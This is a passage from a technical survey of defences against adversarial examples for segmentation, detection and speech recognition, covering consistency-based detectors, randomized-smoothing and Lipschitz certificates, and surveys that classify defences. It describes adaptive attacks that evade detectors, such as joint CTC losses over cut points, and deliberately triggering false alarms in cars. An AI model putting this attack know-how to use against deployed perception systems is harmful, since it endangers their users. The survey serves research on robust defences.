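According to the benchmark paper, PAD resists adaptive attacks because it is difficult to optimise gradients through the Segment Anything Model. The paper attributes the relative robustness of DIFFender, a diffusion-based patch defence, to randomness that makes adaptive attacks hard to train. Both explanations describe gradient masking, so attackers might still break these defences by approximating the gradient better or averaging over more random draws.

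The explanation for two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, is more convincing. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network, and Jedi looks for areas where the pixels are highly disordered. A patch that avoids these properties also loses much of its power to fool the detector. But neither defence was very effective to begin with. Zmask raised the average precision for people only to 56.7%, and Jedi only to 58.9%.

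## Detecting an attack from inconsistent outputs

Detecting an attack is easier than cleaning the input, because the defender doesn't have to recover the right answer. Segmentation and speech models are well suited to detection because they produce many outputs that should agree. A segmentation model should give part of a street scene nearly the same labels whether or not it sees the rest, and a transcript should begin with the same words if the recording stops halfway. A perturbation computed for the whole input may not work on only part of it.

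These detectors give each input a score and flag the input if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, for every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate attacked inputs as less suspicious than clean ones.

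### Segmenting overlapping crops

A segmentation model labels each pixel partly from its surroundings, and cropping the image changes those surroundings. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, use this to test an image:

1. Pick two random crops of 512 × 512 pixels, shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so that they share about 77 to 88% of their area.
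2. Segment each crop separately.
3. Compute the mean intersection over union (mIoU) between the two sets of labels in the shared area.
4. Repeat this for K pairs of crops and average the results.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is below the lowest value found on a set of clean images.

On a clean image, the labels disagreed mainly along the edges of objects. Xiao and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes with versions of Dense Adversary Generation and Houdini that make the model output a cartoon cat or a single colour instead of the street. With one pair of crops, the AUC against Houdini was 0.92 to 0.97. With five or more pairs, it was 1.00 against both attacks.

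Five pairs contain 1.25 times as many pixels as a full Cityscapes image, so the check roughly doubles the computation. Fifty pairs, which Xiao and colleagues found sufficient against attackers who know the method, contain 12.5 times as many.

### Transcribing half a recording

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to speech. The method transcribes the first part of a recording on its own, usually the first half, and compares the result with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript. The score is the word error rate (WER) between the two.

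In one example, the full transcript of a clean recording begins "then good bye said the rats", and transcribing only the first half gives "then good bye said the raps". One word in six differs, so the word error rate (WER) is 17%. After an attack, the full transcript is "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but transcribing only the first half gives "he goes cancer". None of these words matches the first three words of the full transcript, "hey google please", so the WER is 100%. Any threshold between 17% and 100% would separate the two recordings.

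Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the method detected adversarial recordings with an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Using the first four fifths of the recording and counting wrong characters raised the LibriSpeech figure to 0.969. A small neural network trained directly on clean and adversarial recordings reached only 0.712 and 0.645. The method needs speech of some length, so Yang and colleagues did not apply it to one-second voice commands.

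Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own check. Altering only the first half of the recording produced the target sentence in 2% of cases. Attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed, because the recogniser transcribed the joined recording differently from its parts. Attacking the whole recording and its first half together worked much better, and lowered the check's AUC to 0.607 if the defender also used the first half. They therefore recommended cutting the recording at a random point. When the attacker and defender both chose their cutting points at random, the AUC was about 0.87.

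### Why the speech check failed

Tramèr and colleagues defeated the random version with an attack very similar to that last one. With t as the target sentence, they minimised

CTC(whole recording, t) + CTC(first part, beginning of t)

where CTC is the usual connectionist temporal classification loss. Yang and colleagues had thought the check hard to attack because comparing two transcripts gives no gradient. But the attacker doesn't need to differentiate the comparison. Each transcript has its own loss with an ordinary gradient, and if both reach their targets, the two transcripts agree.

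The attacker has to take the second target, which is for the first part of the recording, from the sentence they want. The transcript of the whole recording is still changing during the optimisation, so using it to set this target could make the two losses work against each other.

To deal with the random cutting point, Tramèr and colleagues optimised their examples for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at once. The examples also passed the check at points in between. Every attack produced the target sentence and evaded the detector. The median perturbation had a peak of 46 on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector, so the check made the attacker's noise only about 1 decibel louder.

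In the original tests, Yang and colleagues' attacks often failed even though they set no limit on the perturbation. This was a warning sign, because an unlimited attack should always succeed eventually. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the attack's implementation but could not check because Yang and colleagues had not released its code.

### Has the segmentation check faced an equally hard test?

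The evidence that the crop check is robust still comes mainly from Xiao and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues did not include it among the thirteen defences they attacked. Xiao and colleagues' adaptive attacker selects K random crops and pushes the outputs for the whole image and each crop towards the matching parts of the target. The crop check's AUC stayed close to 1.00. Their attacks were at least strong enough to defeat a simpler detector, which compares the labels before and after blurring the image, and its AUC fell to zero in some settings.

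Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness. A 512 × 512 crop can start at 788,481 positions in a Cityscapes image, and attacking more crops at once greatly increased the computation. The speech attack casts doubt on this argument, because an attack that covered three cutting points also covered the points between them. Crops that start a few pixels apart are also almost identical. An attacker could draw new crops at every step and average their gradients, as in expectation over transformation. Such an attack might still need a visible perturbation. Xiao and colleagues limited their perturbations to an L2 distance of 0.06, above which they considered the changes very visible.

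The targets were also unusually easy to notice because they replaced the entire street scene. Suppose the area shared by two crops contains 100,000 pixels of road, 99,000 of building and 1,000 of pedestrian, and an attack makes the model label the pedestrian as road in only one crop. The IoU is 99% for road and 100% for building. Xiao and colleagues define the score as the average over only the classes that appear in both sets of labels, so it excludes the pedestrian and comes to 99.5%. Counting the missing class as zero would lower it to 66%. If the attack erases the pedestrian in both crops, the labels agree and neither version of the score reveals the attack.

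An attacker can also perturb only part of the image. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) changed small regions away from the cars and pedestrians they wanted the model to mislabel. Networks that use more context, such as PSPNet, were more vulnerable, even when the altered regions covered less than 1% of the image. Two heavily overlapping crops will often each contain both the altered region and the car, and the network may then mislabel the car in the same way in both crops.

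Nakka and Salzmann propose a different detector that needs only one pass through the network. At each layer, it measures how far a pixel's features are from those typical of any class in the training images, and a small classifier combines the distances. The detector can mark the pixels whose labels the attack changed, even if their colours are unaltered. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers can get past many detectors by making an image's internal features match those of a natural image, so a detector based on features needs to withstand that attack in particular.

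### WaveGuard: comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes a recording twice, once as it is and once after a transformation such as filtering. It raises an alarm if the share of characters that differ between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. The second transcript doesn't need to be correct. In one example, an attack meant to be transcribed as "hey google cancel my medical appointment" became "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment" after the transformation, which is different enough to reveal the attack.

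The tests applied five transformations to 100 recordings. Three are simple: filtering, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and reducing the sampling rate and then restoring it. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One uses a mel spectrogram, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and the other uses linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the vocal tract as a filter.

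When attackers didn't know about the check, it detected targeted attacks with AUCs that were nearly all 0.99 or 1.00. Universal perturbations were harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97. They only garble the original words, so the transcript changes less when the transformation weakens the perturbation.

Hussain and colleagues' adaptive attack adds the losses for both transcripts, much like the attack that broke the speech check. The table shows the AUC against Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack and against this adaptive one. The peak is the largest change to any sample, on average, measured on the 16-bit scale. Without a defence, the attack needed a peak of 81, or −45.3 dB relative to the speech.

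| Transformation | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Peak of adaptive attack | Loudness (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 | −44.1 |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 | −36.7 |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 | −32.7 |
| LPC, limit of 500 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 500 | −29.4 |
| Mel spectrogram, limit of 500 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 500 | −29.4 |
| LPC, limit of 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 2,167 | −16.7 |
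| Mel spectrogram, limit of 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 2,461 | −15.1 |

The simple transformations gave little protection, but to defeat the mel spectrogram, the attacker needed noise with about a sixth of the speech's peak amplitude, which anyone would hear.

The test may overstate how well the last two transformations work. With the perturbation's peak limited to 500, the attack on the mel version produced the target sentence from the untransformed recording only 34% of the time, although attacks on an undefended recogniser succeeded every time with a peak of 81. The optimiser therefore often failed at even the easier half of its task. Gradient masking could be part of the reason, because rebuilding sound from a mel spectrogram takes a long iterative computation. Hussain and colleagues gave both losses equal weight and ran 5,000 steps, so an outside attacker might do better with other weights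 or a longer search.

Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested WaveGuard independently, though with a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients. The attack changes only sounds that louder ones mask, either amplifying them to the limit of audibility or deleting them. It can make the transcript wrong but can't produce a chosen transcript. WaveGuard detected these recordings less well than those from two earlier attacks, which is consistent with WaveGuard's weaker results on universal perturbations.

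Speech rebuilt by a vocoder could also be a problem. Liao and colleagues found that their feature attack, computed on Whisper small, transferred to Whisper tiny and large when those models preprocessed the recording. This experiment did not test WaveGuard, which would still raise an alarm if the two transcripts were wrong in different ways.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106.

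Catching the last 5% of attacks would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to about half. Hussain and colleagues make the same point about voice assistants, where legitimate commands vastly outnumber attacks. They prefer the mel spectrogram because it catches the largest share of adaptive attacks at very low false-alarm rates.

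The AUC is a poor measure of performance at low false-alarm rates. A detector might give 6% of clean recordings a more suspicious score than any attack, and all other clean recordings a less suspicious one. Its AUC would be 0.94, but it would catch no attacks unless the defender accepted a false-alarm rate of at least 6%. Another detector with the same AUC could catch 94% of attacks without a single false alarm.

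Small test sets also can't show that false alarms are very rare. Hussain and colleagues report very high detection rates for targeted attacks and no false alarms, but they tested only 100 clean recordings. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would flag none of 100 clean recordings about 5% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean recordings without a false alarm.

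### What to do after an alarm

A voice assistant can ask the speaker to repeat or confirm a command, so a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds. A driving system has to keep steering while it determines whether its input is reliable. If it checks ten frames per second and wrongly flags 1% of them, it will raise about 360 false alarms an hour, and braking hard at each one would be more dangerous than most of the attacks.

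The car's response should therefore depend on how likely an attack is. After a single alarm, it could compare the camera's output with radar or lidar, which a change to the camera image doesn't affect, and leave a little more room ahead. If the alarms continue, it could slow down further, ask the driver to take over or stop in a safe place. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because an odd reflection that triggers one will probably trigger the next.

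A self-driving car can use the inconsistent outputs to decide how to respond. If the full image shows an empty road but several crops show a pedestrian, the car can act as if the pedestrian is there. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real pedestrian, but easier to make the car react to one who isn't there. Nakka and Salzmann's detector marks the affected pixels, which would let the car stop relying on that part of the image and go on using the rest.

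An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. A pattern that makes the outputs for different crops inconsistent doesn't have to hide anything, and could be enough to stop a car that pulls over whenever the alarm is triggered. DetectorGuard, a certified defence against patches that hide objects, also responds with an alarm, so its users face the same problem. The car's response to an alarm has to be safe even if someone triggers it deliberately and often.

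## Defences with a proof: certificates for pixels, boxes and transcripts

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within its stated budget can overturn the certified result. For large networks, the proof usually comes from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. Other certified defences limit the network's sensitivity to changes in the input or mask parts of the image.

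### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new model from any existing one. The new model returns the output that the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, it typically shifts each value by about 64 brightness steps. A much smaller perturbation hardly changes the distribution of noisy inputs, so it can hardly change how often the original model gives each output.

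Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact limit in 2019. Suppose a class wins a share p of the votes at input x, where p is more than half. The worst model with that share has a flat decision boundary at some distance R from x, and the attacker pushes straight towards it. Only the part of the noise along that line can carry a copy across the boundary, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The class therefore keeps the share

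p = Φ(R/σ), which gives R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. No other model with the same share loses votes faster, so for every model

p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

When δ is shorter than the certified radius R, the right-hand side stays above one half. With σ at 0.25, a share of 75% gives a radius of 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17, and a share of 99% gives 0.58.

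Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender counts votes and uses a lower confidence bound. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 93.3%, which limits the radius to 0.38. With 100,000 unanimous votes the limit is 0.95, so a thousand times as many votes increases it only two and a half times. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, put the time for 100,000 votes at about 110 seconds per image, or more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card for 50,000 images.

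### SegCertify: a certificate for each pixel

A segmentation model needs such a proof for millions of outputs at once. Treating the whole segmentation as one answer fails because almost every noisy copy changes the predicted label of at least one pixel, so no single segmentation wins a majority. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel can prevent a useful certificate for the whole image. In addition, if each test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a pixel, a Cityscapes image with 2.1 million pixels could contain about 2,100 false certificates.

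Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solved both problems with an algorithm called SegCertify. It gives every certified pixel the same radius and abstains on the rest:

1. Segment 10 noisy copies of the image and note each pixel's most common class.
2. Segment 100 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class. Using the same copies for both steps would bias the test.
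3. For each pixel, calculate how likely such a count would be if the class's true share were no higher than a threshold τ, usually 0.75.
4. Sort these probabilities and compare the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, where N is the number of pixels and α is the permitted chance of any false certificate.
5. Stop at the first pixel that fails. It and all later pixels get no label.

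Step 4 is the Holm correction. With α at 0.1%, a Cityscapes pixel needs at least 98 of 100 votes to pass the first comparison, although the threshold is 75%. The requirement eases as more pixels pass, falling to 97 votes once about 77% of them have passed. The simpler Bonferroni correction would require 98 throughout.

The same arithmetic limits the radius, which is σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). A higher threshold increases the radius but needs more copies. With 300 copies, Fischer and colleagues saw accuracy decline slowly up to a threshold of 0.92 and then collapse. At 0.94, even 300 unanimous votes can't pass the first comparison.

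The table shows their results on 100 Cityscapes images. "Noise-trained" is the network that SegCertify uses, without the vote.

| Method | Noise σ | Image scale | Radius | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Abstentions (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | Full | – | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noise-trained | – | Full | – | 91 | 57 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SegCertify | 0.25 | Full | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
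| SegCertify | 0.5 | Full | 0.34 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
| SegCertify | 0.5 | Half | 0.34 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
| SegCertify, τ = 0.95 | 0.5 | Quarter | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

Most of the lost mIoU comes from the noise-trained network, which scores 24 points below the undefended one even before the vote. The vote barely lowers accuracy, because SegCertify mostly abstains on pixels that the network would have got wrong or that belong to classes the test ignores. Shrinking the image first helps with strong noise because it averages neighbouring pixels. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, mIoU fell from 42% for the undefended network to 22% at a radius of 0.17.

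An attacker who stays within the radius can make SegCertify abstain at a certified pixel but can't make it certify a different class. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one Fischer and colleagues state, which is that the output at a certified pixel does not change within the radius. For example, if a class has 76% of the votes, a perturbation of length 0.17 can reduce its share to about 51%. The class still leads, but its share is below the 75% threshold, so SegCertify would abstain.

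A radius of 0.17 is also very small for an image of this size. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows about 1,900 of the image's 6.3 million values to change by one brightness step each. Changing every value by one step, as ordinary camera noise might, has an L2 length of about 10. The certificate doesn't cover such noise, although the network may well cope with it.

Later work keeps SegCertify's voting scheme. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) adds diffusion models to it, and *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) arranges the classes in a hierarchy. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier's decision.

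### Faster certificates from Lipschitz networks

A known Lipschitz constant limits how far a network's scores can move when its input changes, so the network doesn't need a vote. LipSSD uses this limit to harden a detector without certifying its output. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify segmentation with a constrained version of DeepLabV3.

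Let M be the gap between the two highest class scores at a pixel, and K the network's Lipschitz constant. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the first score and raise the second by M/2 each, a change of length M/√2. The input must therefore change by at least

r = M / (√2 · K)

To change the labels of several pixels, an attacker must change the scores at each one, and the squares of these changes add up. An attack of length ε can therefore change only a set of labels whose pixels' squared radii sum to at most ε². To limit how many labels can change, Massena and colleagues add the squared radii, smallest first, until they reach ε². If every pixel in a 1,024 × 1,024 image had a radius of only 0.001, an attack of length 0.17 could change the labels of at most 28,900 pixels, or 2.8%, though the proof doesn't identify which ones.

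The table compares this certificate with SegCertify on Cityscapes. The certified accuracy counts abstentions as errors.

| Attack length | Method | Passes through the network | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3 | 0.1 |
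| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster but less accurate at both lengths. A certificate for 0.17 also holds for 0.1, so SegCertify with 120 passes reaches at least 84.8% at both lengths. It does badly with 60 passes because the statistical test requires 95 unanimous votes per pixel at a noise level of 0.2 and an attack length of 0.17. Massena and colleagues therefore had to use stronger noise, which makes the predictions worse.

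The speed gap is partly due to how SegCertify was programmed. Doubling the passes from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so other work takes up most of the minute. Fischer and colleagues report spending 30 seconds per image computing the probabilities in step 3. These depend only on the vote count, which has just 101 possible values when there are 100 votes, so a lookup table would remove most of that work. If the passes alone took six seconds, the Lipschitz network would be about 60 times faster instead of 600.

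In a test on small photographs of pets, using the same Lipschitz network for both methods, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the direct certificate. This suggests that SegCertify's lead on Cityscapes comes largely from using a more accurate network. Massena and colleagues excluded attention-based designs, whose standard layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

They also tested a medical task, outlining polyps in endoscopy images, where a pass takes about 0.05 seconds. They could guarantee only that the network misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels under attacks of length 0.1, and no more than 87% under attacks of length 0.3. These are worst-case limits, and the attacks they tried on the pet photographs did less damage than the certificates allowed. But a surgeon could not rely on a guarantee that allows the network to miss most of a polyp.

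### Median smoothing: limits on where a box can move

A detector's boxes have coordinates, so there is no class to vote on. Averaging the coordinates over noisy copies of the image works poorly, because a few extreme values can shift the average a long way, and if half the copies place a box on one car and half on another, the average lies between them. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median instead, and presents its method as the first certified defence for object detectors.

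The proof turns each coordinate into a series of yes-or-no outputs. For any position v, "the left edge is at v or further left" is such an output, and the inequality for votes limits how much its probability can change. An attack of length ε can therefore move the median only as far as the values that stood at these percentiles before the attack:

lower: Φ(−ε/σ), upper: Φ(ε/σ)

If ε equals σ, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the left edge lies at or left of pixel 96 in 16% of noisy copies, and at or left of pixel 105 in 84%. Then no attack within the budget can move the median outside pixels 96 to 105.

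Chiang and colleagues combine the limits for all four edges into 16 extreme boxes and take the one that overlaps the true object least. They treat the class label as a fifth coordinate. The box is certifiably correct if this worst overlap is above 0.5 and the label can't change.

Boxes from different noisy copies are harder to line up because detectors return lists of varying length. If the detector finds an extra dog in one copy, every later box moves down a place in the list, and the median mixes coordinates of different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by class and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, then sort each group by location. They also remove most of the noise before running the detector, which they do not retrain.

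The tests used attacks of length 0.36 and smoothing noise of 0.25, for which the limits are about the 7th and 93rd percentiles. On 5,000 COCO images, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7%. Smoothing lowered this to 32.0%, and the certified average precision was only 4.2%. Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that any attack could make the detector report. Without the denoiser, the certified figure was 0.4%, and with Faster R-CNN it was 1.5%. Each image took 2,000 passes through the detector.

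The true worst case may be much better than 4%. Dense Adversary Generation lowered the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably loose. However, that attack took only 20 steps and averaged its gradients over five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might have caused more errors.

### Certificates against patches

An L2 radius guarantees almost nothing against printed patches, which can change the pixels they cover by any amount. Proofs against patches rely on masking instead. The defender chooses a set of masks such that every patch up to a given size fits completely under at least one of them. With that mask applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the model must give the same output for both.

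DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defences against patches that hide objects from detectors. DetectorGuard runs a patch-resistant search for objects alongside the ordinary detector, and raises an alarm if the search finds something that none of the detector's boxes cover. For a certified object, its proof guarantees that either the detector still reports the object or the alarm goes off. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on partly masked copies of the image and merges the boxes. It provably keeps at least one reported box overlapping each certified object, without needing an alarm. Neither proof guarantees that the box is accurate, and neither defence prevents an attacker from creating false alarms or false boxes.

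For image classifiers, masking can also recover the correct label. Suppose a clean image keeps its correct label under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One mask covers the patch, and with that mask in place, adding any second mask still gives the correct label. A mask that misses the patch might give a wrong label, but adding the covering mask corrects it. The defender therefore looks for a first mask whose label stays the same under every second mask and returns that label, which must be the correct one.

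*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows a practical gap in this method. The defender can certify a clean image in advance, but can't tell whether an image arriving at a deployed system already contains a patch. The usual certificate requires the classifier to give every masked copy the same label as the unmasked image. If a patch has fooled the classifier, the copy that covers the patch will get a different label, so the system recovers the right label but can't certify it.

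MRCert first checks whether applying any two masks leaves the image's label unchanged. If so, it treats the image as clean and certifies the label only if applying any three masks also leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks, returns that label, and certifies it if it also stays the same under any three.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Of the images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned and certified the right label for 35.1%. PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, certified none of them. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, MRCert's figure was 24.8%. Because its tests are stricter, MRCert certified fewer clean images than PatchCURE, 57.8% compared with 63.5% for the smaller patches. These results are for classification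 only. A detector would have to compare whole lists of boxes between masked copies, and a mask may hide one object while leaving the others visible.

### Why transcripts are hard to vote on

A speech recogniser can transcribe almost every noisy copy of a recording differently. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj found that 100 copies with noise 15 decibels below the speech typically gave 100 different transcripts. Even a fairly reliable recogniser has this problem, because a longer sentence gives it more chances to get a word wrong. If no transcript has a majority, the radius formula gives no certified radius.

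They therefore voted word by word with ROVER, a 1997 tool for combining the output of several recognisers. It lines up the transcripts in time and picks the most common word at each position. The table shows the word error rate (WER) of DeepSpeech 2 on LibriSpeech with added noise but no attack. Without noise, the WER was 9.7%.

| Method | WER, noise 0.01 (%) | WER, noise 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|
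| One noisy copy | 27 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 100 whole transcripts | 27 | 69 |
| Average of the scores from 100 copies | 25 | 62 |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 20 | 50 |
| Trained on noise, one copy | 11 | 16 |
| Trained on noise, ROVER, 16 copies | 9 | 12 |

Training on noise accounts for most of the improvement, and ROVER then removes another 2 to 4 points. Doubling the copies to 32 brought no further gain. Averaging the scores is also vulnerable to attack, because a few copies with extremely confident wrong scores can outweigh all the others.

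The finished defence resisted adaptive attacks far better than an undefended recogniser, but it has no certificate because the radius formula applies to an output with a fixed meaning, such as the class of one pixel. The fourth word of a transcript is not such an output, since copies can gain or lose words and ROVER's alignment depends on all the transcripts together.

A narrower claim would be easier to certify, such as whether a transcript contains the word "unlock". This is a yes-or-no output, so ordinary smoothing can give it a radius. The radius would still be small, at 0.023 with noise of 0.01 and 99% of the votes. For five seconds of speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05, this covers perturbations at least about 56 decibels quieter than the speech, whereas attacks on Whisper caused many errors with perturbations only 35 to 40 decibels quieter.

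### When the guarantee is worth its cost

Heavy sampling matters less if the defender can do most of it in advance, as RRISE, by Park and colleagues, does for image classification. It trains a network to predict the share of votes in a single pass, then subtracts a safety margin measured on a separate set of images. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and after about 100,000 images it had saved more computation than the training used.

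The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the margin, but an attacker's images don't. An ordinary network predicts the votes, so an attacker may be able to make it confidently wrong, and nobody has measured the margin on such images. RRISE can estimate how stable a clean image's label is, but this doesn't prove that the system will answer correctly once someone has altered the image.

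The choice of defence therefore depends on how long a system can wait and how large a change it must withstand. A laboratory that analyses stored scans can wait a minute for each image, so it could use SegCertify to find which pixels to trust after a tiny change. A car that processes ten frames per second has 0.1 seconds for each, and only the Lipschitz network is that fast. The car would still need other defences against the much larger changes an attacker can make.

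## How taxonomies sort the defences

Researchers have proposed far more defences than anyone could test on a given system, so surveys sort them into groups. Their criteria differ, and the same word sometimes means different things in different surveys. Most cover only image classification, so their groups don't always suit defences for models that output a list of boxes, a map of pixel labels or a transcript.

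### Sorting by what changes and where

Akhtar and Mian, in their 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, sort defences by the part of the system that the defender changes:

- Training or input: the defender trains the model on adversarial examples, or alters each image before the model sees it, for instance by compressing it.
- Network: the defender adds layers, or changes the loss or the activation functions.
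- Add-on: the defender leaves the original model as it is and attaches another model to it.

Defences that change the network or add to it are further divided into complete defences, which try to give the right answer for an attacked image, and detection-only defences, which only flag the image as attacked.

Akhtar and Mian classify some methods oddly. They put adversarial training under changes to training or input, but discuss its best-known version, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD), under changes to the network. They also count one method as an add-on, although it trains the classifier itself against a second network that generates perturbations. They reason that a developer could train any network this way.

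*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) classifies defences by objective and approach. A defence is proactive if it helps the classifier label attacked images correctly, and reactive if it filters them out. The paper lists six approaches: gradient masking, a second model trained to recognise adversarial images, statistical tests, preprocessing, ensembles of classifiers, and measures of how close an image is to the training images or to a decision boundary. A defence can use several approaches at once.

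Machado and colleagues' table lists more than 60 defences, with the attacks that each was claimed to resist and any later work that defeated it. By their count, attackers had already defeated 27 of them. If the table lists no later work against a defence, that is weak evidence of robustness, because it means only that Machado and colleagues found no successful attack, and perhaps nobody had tried one.

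In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) classify defences mainly by their position relative to the model. "Guards" work around the model, either detecting adversarial inputs or transforming them. "Defences by design" change the model itself, through adversarial training, a new architecture or a certificate. Serban and colleagues also rate each defence's strength from one to three stars. All 19 guards in their table have one star. Of the 19 defences by design without a certificate, only PGD adversarial training has three stars, compared with five of the seven certified defences.

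*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, published in 2025, first separates image classification from object detection. It then groups the defences by approach and records the attacks and datasets on which each one worked. Of the eleven surveys it compares, including itself, only two cover object detection. Some defences are oddly placed, such as ADNet, which appears under "model modification" even though the survey describes it as an independent module that can detect attacks without being tied to a particular model.

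### What "proactive" and "reactive" mean

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call responses to past attacks "reactive" and attempts to prevent future ones "proactive". Their example of a reactive arms race is spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages in images to get past filters that read text. Filter designers responded by storing signatures of known spam images and extracting text from suspicious ones. Spammers then added noise to the images. A proactive designer would list the likely threats, simulate the attacks and build countermeasures before releasing the system.

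Serban and colleagues define the words in much the same way, but they don't use the distinction to sort defences because they argue that most of the literature is reactive. Most research on adversarial examples defends against small, norm-bounded changes to a single input, a threat that is already known.

The table applies the three definitions to the same defences, assuming that the attacks are small, norm-bounded changes.

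| Defence | Machado and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Serban and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training before release | Proactive | Proactive | Reactive |
| Built-in rejection of suspicious inputs | Reactive | Proactive | Reactive |
| Retraining after an attack on the system | Proactive | Reactive | Reactive |

Machado and colleagues classify defences by what happens to the attacked image, so they count retraining as proactive even if it comes after an attack. Biggio and Roli classify them by when the defender acts, which makes a detector proactive if the designer builds it in from the start. The phrase "reactive defence" can therefore mean either a detector or a repair after an incident.

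Biggio and Roli point out that in some applications reactive defences can be more convenient and effective than relying only on proactive ones. A defender can set up honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable services that collect new attacks, then retrain the model on those attacks and have experts check its decisions. How well this works depends on how quickly the defender notices a new attack, which a test on a fixed set of images can't measure.

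### The mitigations that NIST considers resilient

The March 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts mitigations by the attack they address. It covers adversarial examples under evasion, in a separate section from poisoned training data and attacks on privacy. Of the many defences against evasion, it identifies three classes that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification.

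Adversarial training and randomized smoothing usually lower accuracy on clean inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that no input within a given region changes the model's output, but it needs a lot of computation and supports only certain operations.

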